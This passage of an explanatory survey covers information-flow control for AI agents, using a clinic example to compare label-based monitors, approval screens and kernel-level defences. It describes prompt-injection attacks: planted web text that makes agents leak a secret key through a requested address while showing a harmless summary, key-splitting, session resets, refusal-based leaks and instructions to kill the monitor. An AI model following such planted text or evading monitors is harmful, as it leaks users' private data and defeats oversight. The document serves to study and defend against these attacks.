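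CaMeLoT keeps the labels because some confidentiality checks depend on data that is only available while the plan runs. For instance, permission to read a calendar entry may depend on who has been invited, which the software can't determine until it opens the entry. CaMeLoT leaves these checks to CaMeL.

### One label across a chain of tools

A single label for the whole session is cruder than CaMeL's labels, but it works with any agent and doesn't need a fixed program. Chris Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) built such a system, called DSCC, at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*. (Chris Schneider is not the Schneider who wrote *Enforceable Security Policies*.) As motivation, they cite a study of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities required more than one tool.

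DSCC gives each document or database entry one of four levels: public, internal, confidential or restricted. An item may also carry a flag that forbids sending it outside. The session keeps the highest level of any item the agent has accessed, and it keeps the flag if any of those items had one. In one example, an agent reads public product prices and then queries flagged salary data. When it tries to upload a file to the cloud, DSCC blocks the upload and ends the session.

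This ordering rule depends on which data the agent reads, not which tool it calls. The clinic's agent could still send email after opening a fictional record made for staff training. The clinic would have to put the flag on every real record, because the printed runtime checks refuse outgoing calls based on the flag, not the level.

DSCC also has a first phase, which examines the agent's tools before the session starts and rejects combinations that could break a policy. By default, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data that any tool in the set handles. A looser "taint" mode drops that requirement, but still rejects any set that combines confidential data with a tool that sends data out. Schneider and colleagues applied both modes to every pair and triple from a catalogue of 16 policies, which cover 32 tools:

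| Combination | Number | Rejected by default | Rejected in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These figures are shares of possible combinations and don't measure how many attacks were stopped or tasks lost. Schneider and colleagues note that the shares depend on how the catalogue's policies are spread across the four levels. By default, the email policy was incompatible with all 15 others, so an agent with email could not also have a tool governed by any other policy.

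The first phase also ignores order. It rejects a set containing `read_record` and `send_email` even if the agent would always send its emails before opening a record. Only the second phase, which tracks the data during the session, can distinguish the two orders. Schneider and colleagues demonstrated that phase on just three scenarios. Under the published rules, the first phase would have rejected the tools in the salary example before the session began, so the example shows what the runtime check does on its own.

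### Tracking influence inside a model

FIDES and CaMeL get finer labels by controlling what each model sees. Letting one model read everything and then working out which inputs affected its email would be more convenient, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as an open research problem, because language models mix all their inputs. In an ordinary program, software can follow a value from one variable to the next. A language model, however, may translate or summarise a record, or the record may affect which tool the model calls even if the model repeats none of it.

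One way around the problem is to guess which messages mattered and have the model answer again with only those in its context. Siddiqui and colleagues developed such a method, and according to Costa and colleagues, it produces answers of comparable quality with less restrictive labels. The new answer can't contain text from a message the model didn't receive, so a wrong guess makes the answer worse but leaves its label correct.

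NeuroTaint, from April 2026, tries to measure the influence directly. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, designed it to examine the agent's logs after a run, looking for a path from a source, such as a web page, to a sink, such as an email. It first looks for the source's content in the sink:

1. It adds a unique code to each source when the agent reads it, and checks whether the code appears in the email.
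2. It measures how much of the wording the source and the email share.
3. It compares their meanings, using numerical representations of the two texts.
4. It splits a long source into short pieces and compares each piece with the email.

If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint tests whether the source affected the agent's decision. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. The answer is a prediction, and the model also estimates the confidence score attached to it.

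NeuroTaint also stores labels with anything the agent saves to memory. Suppose the clinic's assistant saves a note about Adams on Monday and uses it in an email on Thursday. An ordering rule that resets each session would allow the email, because the assistant hasn't opened a record on Thursday. A label stored with the note would still connect the email to the record.

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, to test this. In half of the scenarios, the source is meant to influence the sink. In one, a web page tells the agent to include a confidential patient note in a research memo and rewrite it in polished language. The agent's model was GPT-4.1 mini. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. Ten of the 13 misses involved meaning that had weakened through repeated paraphrasing or storage in memory. The other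 three involved influences on the agent's decisions.

NeuroTaint reached an F1 score of 0.928, while a baseline that Cai and colleagues call FIDES reached 0.522. Missed flows and false alarms both lower F1. The comparison provides little evidence about the real FIDES, which is designed to stop calls while the agent runs. The baseline examined logs and treated a path from a source tool to a sink tool as evidence of a flow. It raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. It found nothing in a scenario where a poisoned search result redirects the agent to a tool that sends data to an attacker. If the real FIDES's main model had read that result, the context would have become untrusted, and a policy requiring a trusted context would have blocked the call.

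NeuroTaint would help the clinic review last month's emails, but it can't stop an email from leaving because it works after the run. If the clinic used a similar test to decide which emails to release, a miss rate like the one on TaintBench (6.5% of real flows) would let some patient data out. An attacker could also look for phrasings that the test misses.

### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Garby and colleagues rely on proof rather than on estimates like NeuroTaint's. They designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, and proved a security theorem about every program written in it, including programs that ask a model to write code and then run it. Every value and every conversation with a model has a label. When a program sends secret data to a model, the conversation becomes secret, and so does every answer from it.

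The language also closes the gap that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. Suppose a program tells the model "offer Tuesday" only if Adams's test is positive. Raising the conversation's label when the instruction is added wouldn't be enough, because after a negative test the conversation would stay public, and anyone who read it could infer the result from the missing instruction. LLMbda therefore stops the run when code that depends on a secret tries to add to a public conversation.

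The theorem is a version of non-interference, under which what an outsider sees can't depend on the secret. Models are random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of each outcome. It also makes an allowance for runs that never finish, such as those that LLMbda stops. Invented numbers for three pairs of runs show what it permits. In each pair, the two rows differ only in Adams's test result:

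| Pair | Test | Tuesday letter | Wednesday letter | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A | negative | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| B | positive | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| B | negative | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| C | positive | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| C | negative | 30% | 70% | 0% |

Pair A is the ideal. Pair B is allowed, because its rows would match if the unfinished runs had ended with a Wednesday letter. Pair C is forbidden, because its rows could not match however the unfinished runs ended. Formally, the rule requires a single set of probabilities that adds up to at most 100% and is at least as high as both rows for every letter. Pair C would need 70% each for Tuesday and Wednesday, or 140% in total.

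Garby and colleagues also prove a limit on how much unfinished runs can reveal. The statistical distance between the two sets of outcomes is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. For pair B, the limit is (10% + 0%) / 2 = 5%. If a program always finishes, the limit is zero, so the outcomes must match exactly.

To prove the theorem, they define a second way of running each program, which skips any computation as soon as its label becomes secret. This version gives the same result whatever the secret is, and it produces each visible outcome at least as often as the real program does, so it supplies the single set of probabilities that the definition requires. They checked the proof in Lean, along with a proof that the interpreter follows the rules of the language.

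This is a stronger guarantee than explicit secrecy, and it doesn't always require the ordering rule. When everything goes through one context, full protection comes down to banning public output after the agent reads any secret, as Costa and colleagues argue. But an LLMbda program can copy its conversation, use the copy to find the dose in Adams's record, and discard the copy. The main conversation stays public, so the program can still email the pharmacy. Whether it sends that email doesn't depend on the record, except that the run might stop while the model is working on the dose.

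The language also has an `endorse` operation, which marks untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that using it can't leak secrets, although it may let an attacker influence what the agent does. The theorem assumes that each secret has the correct label when it enters the program. It doesn't cover what an outsider could learn from how long a run takes, because the language has no clock. Garby and colleagues tested a banking agent whose tools were functions written in LLMbda that updated a simulated account. A real email server would be outside the language, and the clinic would have to make sure the agent could reach it only through a function that checks the labels.

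## How much useful work is lost, and how can it be won back?

Suppose a nurse gives the clinic's agent four jobs in one message: open Adams's record, email a glove order to a supplier, email Adams his current dose, and email a referral to a heart specialist. If the agent opens the record first, the plain secrecy rule blocks all three emails, including the glove order, which has nothing to do with Adams.

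Reading more data can't lift the ban, because labels can only rise during a session. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves this for labels that list permitted readers. Everything the agent reads either leaves the list unchanged or shortens it, so nothing it reads later can put the supplier back once it is off the list. The clinic can either send the harmless emails without raising the label, or find a safe way to make exceptions.

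### What rising labels cost a group of agents

Researchers call this spread of sensitive labels "label creep". *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured it by simulating groups of agents sharing a task, without using a language model. In the main experiments, each task had 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. An agent kept the sensitive label once it had made a sensitive call, received its result or passed that result along. The measure of lost utility was the share of calls that were sensitive or ran under a sensitive label, since a monitor might refuse those.

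The way the agents were connected affected how many calls fell under the sensitive label. In a star network, every message goes through a coordinator, which picks up the label and spreads it to the agents it later passes results to. With five working agents and four sensitive calls per task, the star put about 5 percentage points more calls under the label than an ideal network with direct links wherever the task needed them. A ring added about 3 points, and a fully connected network added none.

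Larger groups also lost less work, because each agent's separate context helps contain the label. But the clinic would have to monitor the connections between agents, and a fully connected group has 10 connections with five agents and 190 with twenty. Sparser random networks lost almost as little work with far fewer connections. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the loss in every arrangement, which suggests that the clinic should give `read_record` to one agent and supplier orders to another.

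Even the ideal network lost utility, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design alone can't prevent the loss. They count calls at risk rather than failed tasks, so the clinic can't tell from their measure how many emails it would lose.

### Doing the outside step first

The easiest remedy is to schedule actions before the sensitive readings that would block them, such as ordering the gloves before opening the record. *Conflux* (2026) calls this "exposure planning". Its planner chooses an order of readings and actions in which every action is still permitted when its turn comes. It also counts a penalty for each sensitive reading, irreversible action and separate branch of work. The monitor checks each action again when the agent takes it, so a bad plan may waste work but doesn't weaken the rule. The formal results cover plans written in a fixed notation, not a working planner based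 on a language model.

For the nurse's task, reordering the steps saves only the glove order, because the other two emails need the record. It also works only if the agent knows about the glove order in advance. If the nurse asks for gloves later in the same session, the agent has already read the record and can't send the order.

Sending the emails before reading the record doesn't weaken secrecy, but the agent then acts before it has all the facts. If the record shows that Adams is allergic to latex, the agent may already have ordered the wrong gloves. Running a web search first causes a different problem, because the search brings in untrusted text and the integrity rule then blocks the emails.

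### Planning around the labels

FIDES and CaMeL keep data in variables hidden from the planning model, so the agent can open Adams's record and still write to the supplier. *SPA* (2026) extends this to data saved between requests. Its planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, working from descriptions of the saved data but not the values. An agent that stored Adams's dose on Monday could therefore order gloves on Tuesday without the dose influencing the order.

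Hiding data helps only if the model leaves it hidden. Kolluri and colleagues noticed that models in earlier systems had no information about the policies the monitor enforced, so they sometimes revealed a variable unnecessarily and then ran into refusals. To fix this, they built an agent, Prudentia, on top of FIDES. Each tool's description includes its policy, and the model tracks its context's label. Before revealing a variable, the model is supposed to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it will make next.

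Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which marks the data as trusted. Suppose an email contains ten tasks, each requiring a consequential call. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email, they make only one decision. But if they miss a planted instruction in the email, they approve that instruction too.

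Earlier tests had found that such defences reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo. Kolluri and colleagues object that these tests compared guarded agents that could never ask for approval with unguarded agents that could do anything. Real products often ask people to approve consequential actions, so they also measured how often each agent had to ask. The table gives averages over five repetitions with GPT-5:

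| Agent | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Tasks completed with no approvals | Total approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about every consequential call | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| One label for the whole context | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

By this measure, labels save work compared with asking about everything, and giving the model the policy saves much more. The benefit depends on the model, though. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES did (42.5% against 50.3%) and needed three times as many approvals. Prudentia also uses far more input tokens. With o4-mini, it averaged about 31,900 per banking task, compared with 5,400 for FIDES, although most of Prudentia's were cached and therefore cheaper.

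On WASP, a set of browser tasks, Prudentia needed no approvals. The tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to reveal hidden text to decide what to do. In both benchmarks, as in the earlier FIDES experiments, the variables hid only untrusted data. The results therefore support this remedy for the integrity rule, but they did not test it on patients' records.

### Giving the reading to a separate agent

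When a model has to read the record itself, a temporary copy of the agent can do the reading. Kravchenko and colleagues call this copy a child branch in their system, APPA. The child starts with the parent agent's conversation and label, reads the record, and returns an answer in a form the parent fixed in advance, such as a yes or no, a number within limits, or a choice from a list. APPA then discards the child's conversation, so the parent never sees the record.

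The check covers only the answer's form, so a child misled by a planted instruction can still choose the wrong item from the list. As with FIDES, even a yes or no can reveal a test result. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore leave the policy's author to decide how secret and how trustworthy the answer is. If the clinic labels "yes" as public for convenience, it creates a small leak. Discarding the child also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

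The child has to read the data before the parent does. APPA helps by working out, before each call runs, what label it would produce. If `read_record` would shorten the list of people the agent can write to, the agent must either explicitly accept the shorter list or open the record in a child. The same check catches a tool that reads and sends in a single call, which checking only the context's label would miss.

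If APPA refuses a call, it searches for a way to make the call acceptable and tells the agent what it finds. The solution may be to complete a missing earlier step, remove a secret from the message with a program the clinic has registered for that purpose, or have a person or other authority approve that exact email. An approval covers one call and leaves the label unchanged, so the next email needs its own approval. This avoids the problem with the clinic's "since" formula, which let one approval allow every further email until the next reading.

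Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks that they wrote to exercise these mechanisms. In one task, which resembles the clinic's, the agent must confirm that an employee's confidential record is on file, log the check, then send a routine update to the whole company. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of runs and no attack succeeded. Under an open policy, the agent completed 90.5% of runs, but attacks succeeded in 33%. Most of the useful work under APPA depended on how it handled refusals. Its completion rate fell to 56.5% without child branches and to 35% without the suggested remedies, still with no successful attacks.

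APPA did less well on AgentThreatBench, which other people designed. With ordinary prompts, it completed 64% to 76% of runs, depending on the model, 14 to 23 percentage points below the unguarded agent. Part of the gap came from the restricted answers. In three tasks about poisoned memory, a correct answer in the required form often lacked the exact phrase the benchmark's scorer checked for.

### Asking a person

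A person can approve a referral that no label permits, but only if they understand what they are approving. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent. In one scenario, the user has said that an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless to someone who doesn't know the file's history.

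Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval screen, and each version added something to the one before:

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
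| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, first the exact details of the call and then the user's instruction and the history. Stating the consequence probably helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. The estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The clinic's approval screen should at least show that the email draws on Adams's record and repeat the rule against sending it.

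Half of the requests in that study were unsafe, so the volunteers had reason to stay alert. A nurse might see one unsafe request in a thousand. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Unnecessary questions about gloves may therefore make the nurse less likely to notice a stolen record.

Setting rules in advance can reduce the number of questions, but it may also let more unauthorised actions through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared approaches with 113 people who had no professional software background. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and another group approved every action separately. The rules cut the average number of prompts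 from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's unauthorised behaviour. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 unauthorised actions that went through, a person had approved 133.

### The nurse's task, counted

The table compares three of these remedies, and a combination of two, on the nurse's task. It assumes that she supplies the addresses and approves every legitimate email she is asked about. The reader list for Adams's record is {clinic, Adams}, which excludes the specialist.

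| Approach | Emails sent | Emails blocked | Approvals asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain secrecy rule, record opened first | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Glove order sent before opening the record | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Record hidden in a variable with its own label | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Record opened first, nurse asked about each refused email | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Record hidden, nurse asked about what is still refused | 3 | 0 | 1 |

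Suppose an attacker gets the agent to propose a fourth email containing Adams's record. The approaches that never ask the nurse block it. With approvals alone, she gets four similar questions, one of which is about this email. If the record is also hidden from the agent, she gets only two, and the other is about a referral she is well placed to judge. Combining approvals with hiding the record looks best for the clinic, provided the agent can do its work without seeing the record.

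### Letting a model release the data

Declassification is a deliberate decision to release secret data or lower its label. *Agent libOS* (2026) says a release policy has to specify what may be released, who may release it, where and when. For example, the clinic might allow only the dose to be sent to Adams's registered address after a nurse has confirmed it. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation. They preferred to have a person approve each call.

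In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) give much of that judgment to a second language model. Their system, FlowSeal, protects against outsiders who use ordinary requests to trick an agent into revealing private data. In one attack, the outsider shares a page of true and false statements about someone and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing secret, but the outsider can see from the remaining statements which ones are true.

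FlowSeal intercepts every call that could send data out. It allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks messages to blacklisted ones. For any other recipient, a separate model receives the proposed message and the protected records that the agent has read, and returns SAFE or BLOCKED. This checker doesn't see the conversation, so the outsider can't use the conversation to persuade it that the request is routine. If a message is blocked, the agent can ask the data's owner for consent to share particular records with that recipient.

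Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. The attack with true and false statements obtained 75.6% of the items from an agent whose prompt contained a strict consent procedure, and 2.3% from an agent with FlowSeal. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% for the best of the five prompt-based defences.

That useful work depended on the checker. When Shim and colleagues replaced all its answers with BLOCKED, no harmless task succeeded, because the simulated data owners ignored requests for consent. When they replaced all its answers with SAFE, utility rose to 79.4%, but leakage in one attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. The paper's proof of confidentiality also depends on the checker never wrongly answering SAFE.

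The checker mostly fails on paraphrases, and it sometimes blocks a harmless message that mentions a record by name. It would also be unlikely to catch the assistant that offers Tuesday appointments after a positive test, because no single letter reveals the code. Shim and colleagues excluded prompt injection from their threat model, so their results don't show what happens if a record contains instructions aimed at the checker.

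FlowSeal also withheld data it should have shared. In a test where the owners would consent if asked, it delivered 32.7% of the authorised items, while the four prompt-based defences delivered between 61% and 86%. Its agent asked for consent less often. For the clinic, that could mean a referral never reaches the specialist, even though Adams would have agreed to it.

Other designs give the model less authority. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model can point to evidence for a release but can't authorise the release alone. *Agent libOS* lets a classifier stop a message or refer it to someone else, but doesn't treat the classifier's approval as permission. *GIF* (2026) instead estimates how much each labelled source influenced the output, and its declassifier uses that estimate along with other evidence. Under the *Agent libOS* rule, a model's opinion that the glove order is harmless wouldn't be enough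 to send it. The rule would make the clinic safer from the model's mistakes, but the clinic would recover fewer emails.

### Waiting for several readings

A monitor can also allow a little reading before it blocks anything. *Blocking Slow-Burn Attacks* (Sinha and Zaharia) demonstrates this with a risk score in Omnigent, Databricks' open-source software for agents. In the example, an agent reviews a company's suppliers and emails a report. Each document it opens adds 30 points to the session's score, and the monitor blocks email once the score reaches 50. An attacker has edited the review checklist to request an extra copy for an outside address. The agent opens two documents, which raises the score to 60, so it can't send the report.

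The policy as described would also block the legitimate report, because an ordinary review opens the same two documents and uses the same email tool. Sinha and Zaharia suggest that instead of refusing, the monitor ask a person, who would then have to tell the two emails apart.

With the same numbers, the clinic's agent could open Adams's record and still order gloves, but it could also send that record to an attacker. Opening a second patient's record would then block every email, including the glove order. A score makes more sense for data that is harmless in small amounts, such as individual appointment times that together reveal who the clinic's patients are. One medical record is enough to do harm. If the clinic makes each record worth 60 points, reading one blocks all email, and the score has the same effect as the plain secrecy rule.

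## What must the monitor see and trust?

Every guarantee described so far requires that all calls that can return patient data or carry data out pass through the monitor, and that the agent can't alter or restart the history the monitor uses. James Anderson described such a checker in 1972 and called it a reference monitor. Code alone can't ensure that a clinic has one. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a monitor that sits between an agent and its tools, and says that whoever deploys it must route every call through it. If a developer leaves a second mail program within the agent's reach, the record can get out even though the proofs about the rule still hold.

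### Reads and sends under another name

A tool that fetches web pages is usually listed as a reading tool, but the address it requests can carry data out, as in the attack on Notion's agent. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silent Egress* with an agent asked to summarise a web page. The software automatically loaded the page's title, description and text into the model's context. One of these contained an instruction to "verify connectivity" by requesting an address that included the user's secret key. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary shown to the user looked harmless.

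The setup favoured the attacker because the model was small (Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters), its instructions were minimal, and the secret was already in its context. The 88% success rate is therefore weak evidence about current models, but the same route exists in any agent that can request arbitrary addresses.

A monitor that reads only tool calls can miss the start of this attack as well as the end. The software loaded the page without a call from the model, so the trace may not show that untrusted text arrived, and the integrity rule would not trigger. The clinic should turn off automatic previews or have the software report each one to the monitor as an event.

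Lan and colleagues also compared defences, running each 30 times. A warning in the model's instructions cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 67%, and tags marking web text as untrusted made no difference. A list of four permitted domains blocked every request to the attacker, but the test attacker used a domain that was not on the list. A real attacker could use a compromised page on a permitted site, or one that redirects visitors elsewhere.

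In some runs, the planted instruction told the agent to split the key into four pieces and send each one separately. Sensitive data then appeared in the first request in 26% of runs, down from 97%. Splitting may get data past a filter that looks for whole keys, but not past the secrecy rule, which refuses every request after the agent reads sensitive data, regardless of content.

### Who starts a session

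In AgentCore, the caller chooses the session ID and can therefore start a new history at any time. It can't avoid a temporal rule by leaving the ID out, because the gateway then rejects the request. But AWS warns that a new session restarts the count, so a limit on calls applies only within one session. The clinic's secrecy rule has the same weakness, because the new history doesn't include what the agent read in earlier sessions.

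Normally the caller is the clinic's control program, and the model doesn't choose the ID. But an agent that can run code may be able to send its own requests under a new ID. A developer can also cause the problem by accident. When a policy change ends a session, AWS tells callers to start a new one and resend the request. If the control program does this automatically and keeps the old conversation, the model still has Adams's record, but the ban no longer applies.

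To prevent this, the clinic could have its login server issue the IDs, and issue a new one only when the control program also clears the model's context. A reset can't make a precondition rule less strict.

### Data that outlives the session

Clearing the context isn't enough if the agent can save notes, because a note about Adams saved on Monday can still end up in an email on Thursday. The clinic could count opening the notes as reading sensitive data, but then the agent couldn't send anything after checking its notes, even if they held only the pharmacy's opening hours.

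*SPA*, whose planner works from descriptions of saved data, keeps a secrecy label and a trust label with each saved result. A later plan can use the result only through a `retrieve` step, which restores both labels. Thursday's email then gets the same check as if the agent had just opened the record. Labels also spread through conditions. If a plan sends an email offering Tuesday after a positive test and one offering Wednesday after a negative test, both emails inherit the secrecy label of the test result.

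*SPA* tested this by turning 97 tasks from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, into conversations of two to five turns and planting the attacks at the start. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs with label checks and 0.3% without. The rate was only 0.6% even when the planner could read the saved values directly. So few attacks worked without protection that the test can't show how much the labels help, and *SPA* acknowledges that this attack only weakly tests poisoned memory.

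The drop in completed tasks was much clearer. Without any attack, the checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly by rejecting plans that passed untrusted tool results to consequential actions. A clinic that enforced only the secrecy half of the checks might lose fewer tasks, but the experiments didn't measure the two halves separately.

### Several agents, several logs

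Suppose one agent reads Adams's file and passes a summary to a second agent, which writes the clinic's letters. The second agent's log has no record of reading the file, so its monitor lets it email anyone. The clinic needs either one log for both agents or a label that stays attached to the summary.

AgentCore can share a history along a chain of agents and gateways by passing a token from one to the next. According to AWS, this happens automatically between its own components in the same account and region. If a request passes through outside software, such as another company's gateway, the clinic must write code to forward the token. Sessions don't extend across accounts or regions. The clinic's rule also matches only record reads made through the gateway that handles the email, so the simplest arrangement is to put `read_record`, `search_web` and `send_email` behind the same gateway.

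A monitor also has to trust the log's record of where data came from, and an attacker who can forge that record can defeat a correct rule.

### What a refusal reveals

Suppose an attacker plants a web page that tells the agent to open a famous actor's record. If the clinic's system returns "access denied" instead of "no such patient", the reply reveals that she is a patient there, and the agent can email that to the attacker. Chinaei calls this pattern causality laundering. Because the monitor blocked the read, no record entered the context, so a rule that counts only successful reads allows the email.

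Earlier systems differ on whether a refused call leaves a record. ContrAgent removes it from the history, which is safe only if the refusal itself reveals nothing secret. Dogwood logs an `error` event, which a rule could use as a trigger.

Chinaei's monitor, ARM, records each refusal, links it to the agent's next call, and blocks that call. He tested ARM on three attacks he had written, only one of which relied on a refusal. No language model chose the calls. ARM blocked all three attacks and took less than a millisecond to decide. He didn't measure how many harmless calls it would block, and there could be many, because agents often respond to a refusal by trying something acceptable. As printed, the algorithm would block every call after the first refusal until the session ends, because it records each block as a new refusal. Chinaei says the method can miss leaks that come several calls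 later, so he presumably meant the block to cover only one call.

The clinic can more easily give the same answer for a missing patient as for a protected one. It can still explain refusals under the secrecy rule, because those depend on which calls the agent has made, not on what a record says. If the record system can't give uniform answers, the clinic can treat a refused attempt to read a record as a trigger.

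### Argus follows data through the kernel

An agent that can run shell commands can send data out without calling `send_email`. A single command can open a file, compress it and upload it, while the trace shows only that the agent ran a command. But to open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Two systems from November 2026 enforce rules at the system-call level.

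Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, present Argus, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel using a feature called eBPF. It works with an existing agent without changes to the agent's code:

1. The operator lists sensitive files. When one of the agent's processes opens such a file, Argus marks the process as tainted.
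2. Taint spreads to any file the process opens for writing, to the processes it starts, and through the pipes that connect programs. Since a command's output returns to the agent through a pipe, the agent becomes tainted too, along with every command it runs later.
3. When a tainted process tries to send data, Argus pauses it before anything leaves. The send goes ahead if the user's request named the destination. Otherwise a language model, GPT-4.1 mini in the tests, decides whether it fits the request, and must report at least 70% confidence to allow it.
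4. If the answer is no, Argus kills that process but lets the agent continue. After ten such interventions, it ends the session.

Once the agent is tainted, it is in the *triggered* state of the clinic's three-state machine. Unlike that machine, Argus allows exceptions, and a language model decides some of them.

Kashyap and colleagues ran 126 attack scenarios five times on each of four models, and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. The table covers the 111 scenarios that don't include an attempt to shut down the monitor. The false alarm rate is the share of 43 harmless scenarios in which Argus raised an alert.

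| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | Attacks that succeeded with Argus | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

(The published figure for GPT-5.1 with Argus is 38.9%, because it includes 15 attacks on the monitor that the figure without Argus leaves out.)

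An attack also counts as stopped if the model ignored the planted instruction, which explains much of Opus's result. Argus did best against attacks that ran unusual commands and worst against attacks that resembled ordinary work. With GPT-5.1, 12 of the 15 attacks planted in search results still succeeded, which is a problem for a clinic whose agent searches the web all day. The agents still completed about 97% to 98% of their tasks.

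Argus did better at protecting itself. In 15 scenarios, the planted text contained instructions to find and kill the monitoring program, and no attempt succeeded with any model. The program runs under a separate user account, outside the group of processes the agent controls.

The only overhead the paper reports is the 21.2 milliseconds it takes to attach Argus at the start of a session. It doesn't report how long sends are paused, and some pauses include a call to a language model. Each copy of Argus follows only one agent's processes, so it would miss a summary passed between two separately running agents.

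### Tether runs the command on trial

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) first runs each command in a disposable sandbox. The command works on a temporary layer over the real files, and a proxy holds its network requests. Tether records the system calls and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. If the policy allows the actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. If not, it discards both.

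Tether keeps a label for each file as well as one for the agent's context. Suppose the clinic's agent can use a shell, and `letter.txt` starts out public:

| Command | Decision | Label of `letter.txt` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Upload `letter.txt` | allow | public |
| Copy Adams's file over `letter.txt` | allow | secret |
| Upload `letter.txt` again | refuse | secret |

The first and third commands are identical, so a check on the command's text can't distinguish them. Copying the data through several temporary files wouldn't let the agent evade the monitor, because the label follows each copy.

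Sistla and colleagues show that Dogwood can't do this with a single precise rule, because it logs events but doesn't label files. Its rules need a separate pattern for every sequence of copying actions. With three kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to four copies takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and these still miss a chain of five. One broad rule could forbid uploading any file written after the secret file was read, but like the clinic's ordering rule, it would also block harmless files.

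Tether uses policies written in Lean, which lets the researchers prove statements about runs of any length. For their test policy, they proved that data labelled "secret" never leaves the local network and that the agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. The proofs start from Tether's list of actions, so they don't cover mistakes in translating system calls into that list. An early version missed hard links, which give one file a second name. When the researchers had a Gemini model try to get past the monitor on ten tasks, the model's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three rounds of fixes.

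The main test replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. For comparison, the researchers tested Claude Code's auto mode on the same runs, using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Tether's perfect score comes from a test that included only runs whose actions it can trace, which excluded background processes and databases. The researchers also refined the policy by checking it against benchmark runs, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work. And since the runs were recordings, no agent could respond to a refusal.

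Some of the false alarms came from searches through every file on the machine. Tether treats such a search as reading all the secret files, even if the agent uses none of their contents. Sistla and colleagues give no figure for overhead. They say that their tracing program, `strace`, slowed the experiments considerably and that a faster one could replace it.

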